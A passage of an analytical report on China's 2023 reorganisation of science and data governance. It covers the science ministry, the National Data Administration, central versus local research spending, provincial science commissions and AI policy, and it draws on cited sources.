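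Cheung calls the new role a "double-edged sword" for the ministry. A decade or so earlier there were rumours that the government would abolish it, but it is now at the centre of national decision-making. He lists the new whole-nation system, basic research, the national laboratories and oversight of the foundation among what it gained or kept, and considers the zones its biggest loss.

It is unclear whether the ministry can handle both the Commission's work and its own. Before the reform, only 364 of its posts were in the ministry proper, and the rest of its staff worked for 23 affiliated bodies. Some of those people presumably left with the four project agencies, which had belonged to the ministry. Cheung describes doing both jobs as a herculean challenge and expects the Commission's demands to take priority. He still thinks the ministry is well placed, mainly because it has done most of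 these tasks for years and only managing the new whole-nation system is entirely new.

Cheung's judgement seems right for drafting plans and circulating guidelines, which a few hundred experienced officials can do. It is less convincing for supervision. A small office that no longer runs projects or zones has to rely on reports from other ministries, which decide what to include. The reform probably gave the ministry more influence over what other departments promise to do, but left it with fewer ways to find out whether they have done it.

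### A new agency for data

In data policy, the reformers created an agency instead of shrinking one. About 15 government organizations already helped regulate data, according to *What does China's newly launched National Data Bureau mean to China* (Xu, 2023), whose title uses an early translation of the agency's name. In July 2022, the State Council had also approved a joint meeting of 20 central bodies, led by the state planning commission, to coordinate the digital economy.

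Some outsiders expected the new agency to replace this patchwork. Brian Hengesbaugh and two colleagues at the law firm Baker McKenzie thought that it would probably control data transfers across the border and the rules on collecting personal information. Neither happened. The official text, translated in DigiChina's *Establishing the National Data Administration (March 2023)* (2023), gave it a different set of duties:

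- from the Cyberspace Administration, which censors the internet and enforces the data laws, it took the plan for a "Digital China", the digitization of public services, smart cities, and the sharing of information between departments and industries;
- from the planning commission, it took planning for the digital economy, the national big data strategy, the basic rules for using data as an economic resource, and the layout of digital infrastructure.

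The planning commission's loss is nominal because it manages the National Data Administration, just as the science ministry's loss of its two largest agencies is nominal. The Cyberspace Administration lost duties to a body outside its control, but it kept data security. In his explanation to the legislature, Xiao Jie said that the existing arrangements for data security and for supervising industry data would stay broadly stable. The Chinese text says only that the government would make duties over data resources "relatively concentrated" (相对集中), a qualification that the English translation omits.

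The reform deliberately separated data development from data security. The China Project's *China's new National Data Bureau* explains that the Cyberspace Administration had been expanding beyond its expertise, into areas such as rural digitization, and that the priority given to security was hurting business. After the Data Security Law took effect in 2021, for instance, Chinese suppliers of metals for electronics became reluctant to share information with foreign customers. An agency responsible only for development could argue against putting security first. The reform therefore unified development policy for data and put a bureaucratic boundary between it and security policy.

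The National Data Administration has vice-ministerial rank and five internal departments, according to Lingua Sinica's *National Data Administration of China*. The Cyberspace Administration has ministerial rank and also serves a Party commission that Xi chairs. The new data agency has to persuade organizations that outrank it to share their data, a worse position than the science ministry had before 2023.

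In a South China Morning Post report carried in The Star, *China launches new data agency as ambitions in AI and digital economy* (2023), an official said the new data agency's portfolio appeared to overlap with those of the Cyberspace Administration and the planning commission's high-tech department. A Tsinghua University researcher expected private companies to hand over data more readily than the police and state security ministries would. He said the agency would have to rely on Ding Xuexiang, who reportedly supervises it. Personal ties may also help, since the agency's first director, Liu Liehong, had been a deputy director of the Cyberspace Administration.

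### How the two data agencies have worked together

Since then the two agencies have often acted jointly. They were among the issuers of a plan for 2024 to 2026, which CSET translated as *Three-Year Action Plan for "Data Factor of Production ×"*, that aims to break down bureaucratic and other barriers to the flow of data. MLex's *China unveils implementation plan to strengthen data security, marketization* (2025) reports that in January 2025 they joined the planning commission, the industry and public security ministries and the market regulator in a plan for the secure circulation of data. This is good evidence of cooperation, because the subject falls on the boundary between the two agencies' responsibilities. The plan encourages companies to appoint chief data officers to make better use of their data, and also directs them to declare important data and accept inspections. Its goals for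 2027 include clear rules and coordination among the parties, according to China Daily's *China to increase data security market size* (2025), so the issuers did not think they had achieved these yet.

But in the same month, the planning commission, the National Data Administration and the industry ministry issued guidelines for a national data infrastructure without the Cyberspace Administration, although the scheme includes identity checks and a secure network. CSET's *Guidelines for National Data Infrastructure Construction* (2025) points out that the text does not identify which ministries will implement or enforce it.

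The agencies mostly keep to separate tasks in everyday work. Bird & Bird's *China Cybersecurity and Data Protection* (2025) reports that in May 2025 the Cyberspace Administration answered companies' questions about exporting important data, while the National Data Administration published work plans, model contracts and notices of pilot schemes.

Nigel Cory, a consultant, makes the strongest claim of conflict. In *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, Cory (2026) said that the agencies' mandates "pull in opposite directions" and that nobody below the level of the Cyberspace Administration can settle their disputes. His main example is a draft on classifying financial data, which the Cyberspace Administration issued in January 2026. It adds a category called "Sensitive General Data" and, in his reading, effectively replaces the central bank's own five-tier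 system. He takes this as proof that the Cyberspace Administration will not leave development to the new agency. The draft does show a regulator extending its reach, but at the central bank's expense rather than the new agency's. Classification is also close to the security work that the Cyberspace Administration was always meant to keep. Cory's point about structure is more persuasive than his example, since the Cyberspace Administration outranks the new agency and would probably win a direct dispute.

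The National Data Administration's own account of its record does not settle whether the reform ended bureaucratic divisions. In June 2026 one of its officials said it had identified 760 typical uses of data across 11 industries, against a target of more than 300, according to Xinhua's *China sees accelerated growth in data value under three-year action plan* (2026). The value of transactions in companies' data products and services rose 39.8% in 2025. But the agency picks the typical uses itself, and growth in the market for company data is weak evidence of whether the police or the tax office share theirs.

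In October 2026 the government added another organization, China National Data Group, a central state-owned company for developing data resources. Its capital comes from the State Council, the Xiong'an New Area, three telecoms companies and two grid companies. Its general manager, Chen Ronghui, was a deputy head of the National Data Administration. China Daily's *New data group to boost digital economy, AI* (2026) reports that at the opening Ding told the company to balance development and security and called for closer cooperation among government departments, local authorities and enterprises. Experts quoted in China Daily's *New group will help boost unified data market* (2026) expect the company to break down data silos, so silos evidently still existed after the National Data Administration's first three years. The company can build networks and process data for customers, but it will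 depend on the same ministries to release their data.

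## Whether provinces and companies follow central direction

Provinces and cities spend about two-thirds of the government's science money, and companies carry out more than three-quarters of China's research and development, so the Commission in Beijing depends on them to carry out almost anything it decides. Their behaviour is also the best test of the two views of the reform. If the Party leadership is in command, provinces should pay for national projects they would not have chosen and give up projects that duplicate their neighbours'. If the reform only moved the divisions elsewhere, provinces should keep bargaining over terms and steering national programmes towards local needs.

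### Who spends the money

Local governments' spending on science overtook the central government's in 2007, as Xiao and Xu (2024) show in *(Re)Centralization*. In 2025 the central government spent 447.3 billion yuan on science and local governments spent 871.1 billion, according to the latest yearly communiqué from the National Bureau of Statistics (国家统计局, *2025年全国科技经费投入统计公报*, 2026).

Most of the trend data comes from earlier editions of the National Bureau of Statistics' *Communiqué on National Expenditures on Science and Technology*, covering 2020, 2021, 2023 and 2024. The 2022 figures come from the news site 环球网.

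| Year | Central share | Local share |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 37.2% | 62.8% |
| 2021 | 35.2% | 64.8% |
| 2022 | 34.2% | 65.8% |
| 2023 | 33.1% | 66.9% |
| 2024 | 33.2% | 66.8% |
| 2025 | 33.9% | 66.1% |

The central share of spending fell mostly before the reform and has barely moved since. In 2025 it was 0.3 percentage points below its level in 2022, the last full year of the old system, so the reform has not recentralized funding. The trend may be turning, since central spending grew by 6.7% in 2025 and local spending by 3.3%, but one year of data is not enough to tell.

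Provinces may be following central direction even though local governments do most of the spending. Xuan Zhaohui, commenting on the 2022 figures in 环球网, took the local share of 65.8% as a sign that local governments were carrying out the national innovation strategy in earnest, through project grants, subsidies, research platforms and investment funds. The figure is consistent with that reading because it shows which level of government spends the money, not who chose the projects. Beijing could therefore gain control over projects without the local share falling.

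Companies are even harder for the central government to steer through its budget. They carried out 3.04 trillion yuan of research and development in 2025, or 77.4% of the national total, and their share has stayed above 77% for four years, according to 央视新闻's *2025年全国共投入研究与试验发展经费突破3.9万亿 保持稳定增长趋势* (2026). The company total is almost seven times what the central government spent on science, although the two figures overlap where the state funds company research.

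### What provinces asked for in return

The centre cannot pay for everything itself, so it negotiates with the provinces to share funding and control of national research programmes, an arrangement called central-local joint action. Xiao and Xu studied three such programmes.

The National Key R&D Programme, which Document 64 created, includes projects that the science ministry runs jointly with provinces. Participating provinces pay every year into a pool that the ministry controls. In 2021 each province had to contribute one yuan for every two from the central government, and in 2022 the ministry raised this to one for one.

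In return, the province gets a say in how the projects are run. The first joint project, a 2017 agreement with Guangdong on broadband and new networks, had 21 research tasks. Guangdong helped write the guidelines, examine the applicants and evaluate the results. For certain tasks, anyone from outside the province who wanted to be the director first needed approval from Guangdong's science office. The office also chose the outside body that assessed the application. Xiao and Xu conclude that this much provincial influence makes the projects less effective at carrying out national goals.

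When the ministry opened the scheme to more provinces in 2021, mainly poorer, rural ones joined. About 77% of the work concerned agriculture, and Shanghai did not take part. A poor province doubles its research money by joining, whereas a rich one with good laboratories and its own programmes gains less from paying into a pool that someone else controls. But this leaves national priorities such as chips without the places best able to work on them. Shanghai alone accounted for 258 billion yuan of research and development in 2025.

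The second programme, the National Centers of Technological Innovation, brings companies, universities and institutes together to turn research into products. Until 2020 the central government expected businesses to pay for most of the construction. For the high-speed rail centre in Qingdao, the state-owned train maker CRRC was to invest 14.2 billion yuan over five years. But the rail centre was a non-profit body and CRRC could not invest without an assured return, so it withheld the money, which delayed construction and research. In 2021 the central government changed the rules and made local governments the main backers, promising national projects, and subsidies after evaluation.

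State ownership did not make CRRC follow central direction, because the state had also told it to make a profit. The state-led innovation consortia could face the same problem, though they may avoid it if the government actually changes what each member gains from the work.

In the third programme, a national fund buys stakes in local investment funds that bring research to market. In 2021 the government lowered the minimum central stake from 20% to 10% so that it could spread its money over more funds, and the central share of the local funds fell to a record low of 20.9%. The same regulation sought more central control over the funds. It required each local fund to invest at least three times the central contribution, and more than half of its own equity, in commercializing technology, and it replaced many of the earlier rewards with penalties.

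Most of these data predate March 2023, so they show the problem the reform faced but cannot show its effect. They do explain why a stronger commission in Beijing might not be enough. Guangdong negotiated what it would get in return for its money, and CRRC followed a different instruction from the same state, so neither was defying an order.

The central government now involves the richer regions by building innovation centres jointly with local governments, including one for Shanghai and the Yangtze Delta. In June 2026 the neighbouring province of Jiangsu told its officials to join that scheme and support Shanghai's leadership of it, according to Xinhua Daily (新华日报). Shanghai had stayed out of earlier joint projects, so this change supports the view that central direction has become stronger. The evidence would be better if the governments had published how they divide the costs and who can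 overrule whom.

### The provincial science commissions

Many provinces have used the freedom the 2023 plan gave them to create science commissions modelled on the central one, and observers disagree about the significance of these commissions.

When Henan and Inner Mongolia set up their own commissions in 2024, Trivium China's *Localization vs. centralization* called them local outposts of the central Commission, but took them as a sign that science policymaking "may be less centralized than we thought." Cheung instead sees them as a way for the central Commission to push science to the top of provincial agendas, where it had not usually been. He counts more than ten by mid-2024, many led jointly by the provincial Party secretary and the governor.

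By the end of that year, half the provinces had one, according to *Impatient for tech breakthroughs, the Communist Party is pushing aside private initiatives*, a comment from MERICS, a German research institute on China. MERICS sees the Party taking control "at the expense of state organizations and private capital." It cites Liu Fan, a professor at Wuhan University's School of Marxism, who says local government is too fragmented to advance science effectively without the Party's guidance.

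Liu's point is about divisions within a province, which the commissions probably help to reduce. A Party secretary and a governor acting together can overrule any provincial department. But they already ran the province, so making them heads of a commission raises the rank of science in their government without adding anyone who answers first to Beijing. A province that is less divided may even bargain harder with Beijing.

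Reports from 2026 describe the commissions' work, though mostly in the formal language of official meetings. On 20 September Yin Hejun met the leaders of Sichuan and Chongqing in Chengdu to discuss their joint innovation centre. Sichuan Online (四川在线) lists him as both minister and head of the central Commission's office. It lists Sichuan's Party secretary and governor and Chongqing's mayor as heads of their own science commissions. The science ministry presented the key tasks for 2026, and other central departments reported their progress on them. Yin said the centre should concentrate on "what a strong country needs and what localities can do" (强国所需、地方所能). He promised a regular mechanism for cooperation and said both sides would raise their spending.

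A similar meeting took place in Xi'an on 30 November. The science ministry reported on drawing up and carrying out the Xi'an centre's 2026 tasks, and Shaanxi province and two of its cities presented their own plans, according to Science and Technology Daily (科技日报). In Jiangsu, the provincial commission studied instructions from central meetings and then discussed a provincial plan for AI-driven research. It told officials to serve both national strategic needs and "the needs of Jiangsu's development."

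These meetings fit either reading. A province's leaders attend a meeting to hear about the central task list, and ministries have to account for their part in it. Yet the minister also asks for local money and offers local choice, which suggests that the ministry needs local consent.

Three kinds of evidence would distinguish between the readings. The first is a case in which the central Commission or its office made a province cancel or rewrite a plan the province wanted to keep. The second is provincial budgets, which would show whether local money had moved into national tasks with little local benefit. The third is promotion records. If provincial leaders rose or fell according to how they carried out the Commission's tasks, they would have a strong reason to obey.

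MERICS noted that venture capital investment in China had fallen by 40% in a year, which had made the "Hefei model", in which local officials act like venture capitalists, more popular. Xi endorsed the model in October 2024, so the Party was supporting local initiative while it was setting up provincial commissions. The funding slump has since eased. New funds in the equity investment market raised more than 1 trillion yuan in the first half of 2026, 49% more than a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *China outlines sci-tech priorities for 2026-2030 to underpin high-quality development* (2026). Xinhua does not separate private money from state money, so officials like those in Hefei may be responsible for much of the recovery.

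### The gap between research and industry

Provinces and companies that follow central direction might still not deliver what the centre wants. Jeroen Groenewegen-Lau, head of the MERICS science and technology programme, argues that the main limit on the new whole-nation system is the gap between research bodies and industry, which Chinese officials call "two layers" (两张皮).

In *Whole-of-Nation Innovation*, Groenewegen-Lau (2024) compares invention to going from zero to one, and mass production to going from one to 100. China does well near both ends. It publishes a growing share of the world's most cited papers and is very good at scaling up proven technology. It struggles around the one, when a laboratory result has to become a first working product. Companies avoid risky basic research because they regard it as the state's job, and many researchers feel little urgency about what industry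 needs. Beijing has several remedies, including open calls and innovation consortia, but Groenewegen-Lau finds them piecemeal and slow because the state is also trying to centralize control.

He also doubts that the state is concentrating its resources. He found no authoritative public list of key technologies and no list of who is responsible for each. Naughton and colleagues estimated that there are about fifty priorities, which seems to him far too many. He calls innovation and industrial policy "still fragmented across many partially overlapping platforms and initiatives."

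The list may be secret. According to Cheung, Yin said in 2024 that the Commission had approved several major national projects, of which only the one on the deep earth is public. Secrecy is a fair but incomplete explanation, since Groenewegen-Lau also cites data on research funding, investment, publications and patents, none of which show a clear ranking. These data might miss secret military work, but they would probably show a large shift of civilian money.

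A better reply is that China has been getting results despite the gap. In 2018 Science and Technology Daily listed 35 "chokepoint" technologies that other countries controlled. Cheung reports that a 2023 review in the Chinese media put the number at 14. If that count is even roughly right, the two layers did not stop Chinese industry from replacing a lot of foreign technology. But the review appeared three months after the reform, so the credit belongs to the earlier arrangements. The progress also fits Groenewegen-Lau's own view that Beijing directs industry much more successfully than research, because most of the listed technologies already existed abroad and China had to reproduce them.

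Companies have only begun to invest in basic research. Their spending on it rose by 14.2% in 2025, according to 央视新闻, and by 38.3% in the Yangtze Delta, according to Xinhua, but from a tiny base. Universities and government institutes accounted for 88.6% of that year's growth in basic research, which implies that companies spend only about 1% of their research money on it. Basic research at central institutes and universities grew by 18.5%, faster than at companies nationally.

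The science ministry evidently accepts the diagnosis. At a press conference on 29 September 2026, vice-minister Zhang Guangjun said that the government would stop producing results first and looking for uses afterwards. Scientists, industry and users would help to organize national research tasks, and officials would judge technologies by their use and products by their performance in the market, according to Beijing News (新京报). Companies would also take part regularly in national decisions on science. If the ministry does this, it will narrow the gap by giving companies more influence over central decisions, rather than by making them follow central direction.

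### Artificial intelligence

AI is a useful test because the leadership cares about it, foreign governments restrict the chips it needs, and private companies do much of the work.

The centre sets the priorities. At the same press conference, Yin announced major national research tasks for the 2026–2030 five-year plan. The frontier tasks cover AI, quantum technology and biomanufacturing. Those in key industrial fields include integrated circuits and machine tools, and the basic research tasks include "intelligent scientist systems". Yin said the ministry would carry out the tasks with other departments, localities and companies.

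Central control goes deepest in chips. Yin promised work at every stage from research to production, and the secret lithography project in Shenzhen is already part of a central strategy. The state also has an investment fund for integrated circuits, which Groenewegen-Lau mentions as a precedent for the whole-nation system. More broadly, Beijing News reports that the government has raised the quota of cheap central bank loans for technology and industrial upgrading to 1.2 trillion yuan and cut the interest rate to 1.25%. Commercial banks choose who receives these loans, on terms set by Beijing.

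The central government has less control over how its priorities are carried out. The September tasks include AI as a field but do not specify which models or products to build. Companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba make those choices, while city governments decide how much to subsidize computing for local firms. The provinces also add their own plans. Jiangsu's commission discussed its AI programme in June, Chongqing promised in September to work with Sichuan to expand uses of AI, and Shaanxi promised in November to support AI-driven research.

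All of these governments were following a national priority, but they may also have been duplicating one another's work, which Xi complained about in July 2025. A province can easily obey the centre on AI while pursuing its own interests, because the instruction is so broad that almost any local project satisfies it. Lieberthal expected bargaining under loose policies of this kind.

Some of this looseness may be deliberate, in line with the advice of Chinese specialists. If the leadership chose to leave models to companies, it has not lost control of them. Such delegation fits Bartley's hybrid model and is not by itself evidence of fragmentation. Duplicated local investment is better evidence, because the leadership has said it does not want duplication.

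On balance, AI favours the view that divisions persist below the top, with chips as the main exception. The September tasks are too new to change that view. They range from controlled nuclear fusion to food safety and weather forecasting, so they do little to address Groenewegen-Lau's complaint about priorities. Neither published account explains how the ministry, the provinces and the companies will divide the costs, or who will be held responsible if a task fails.
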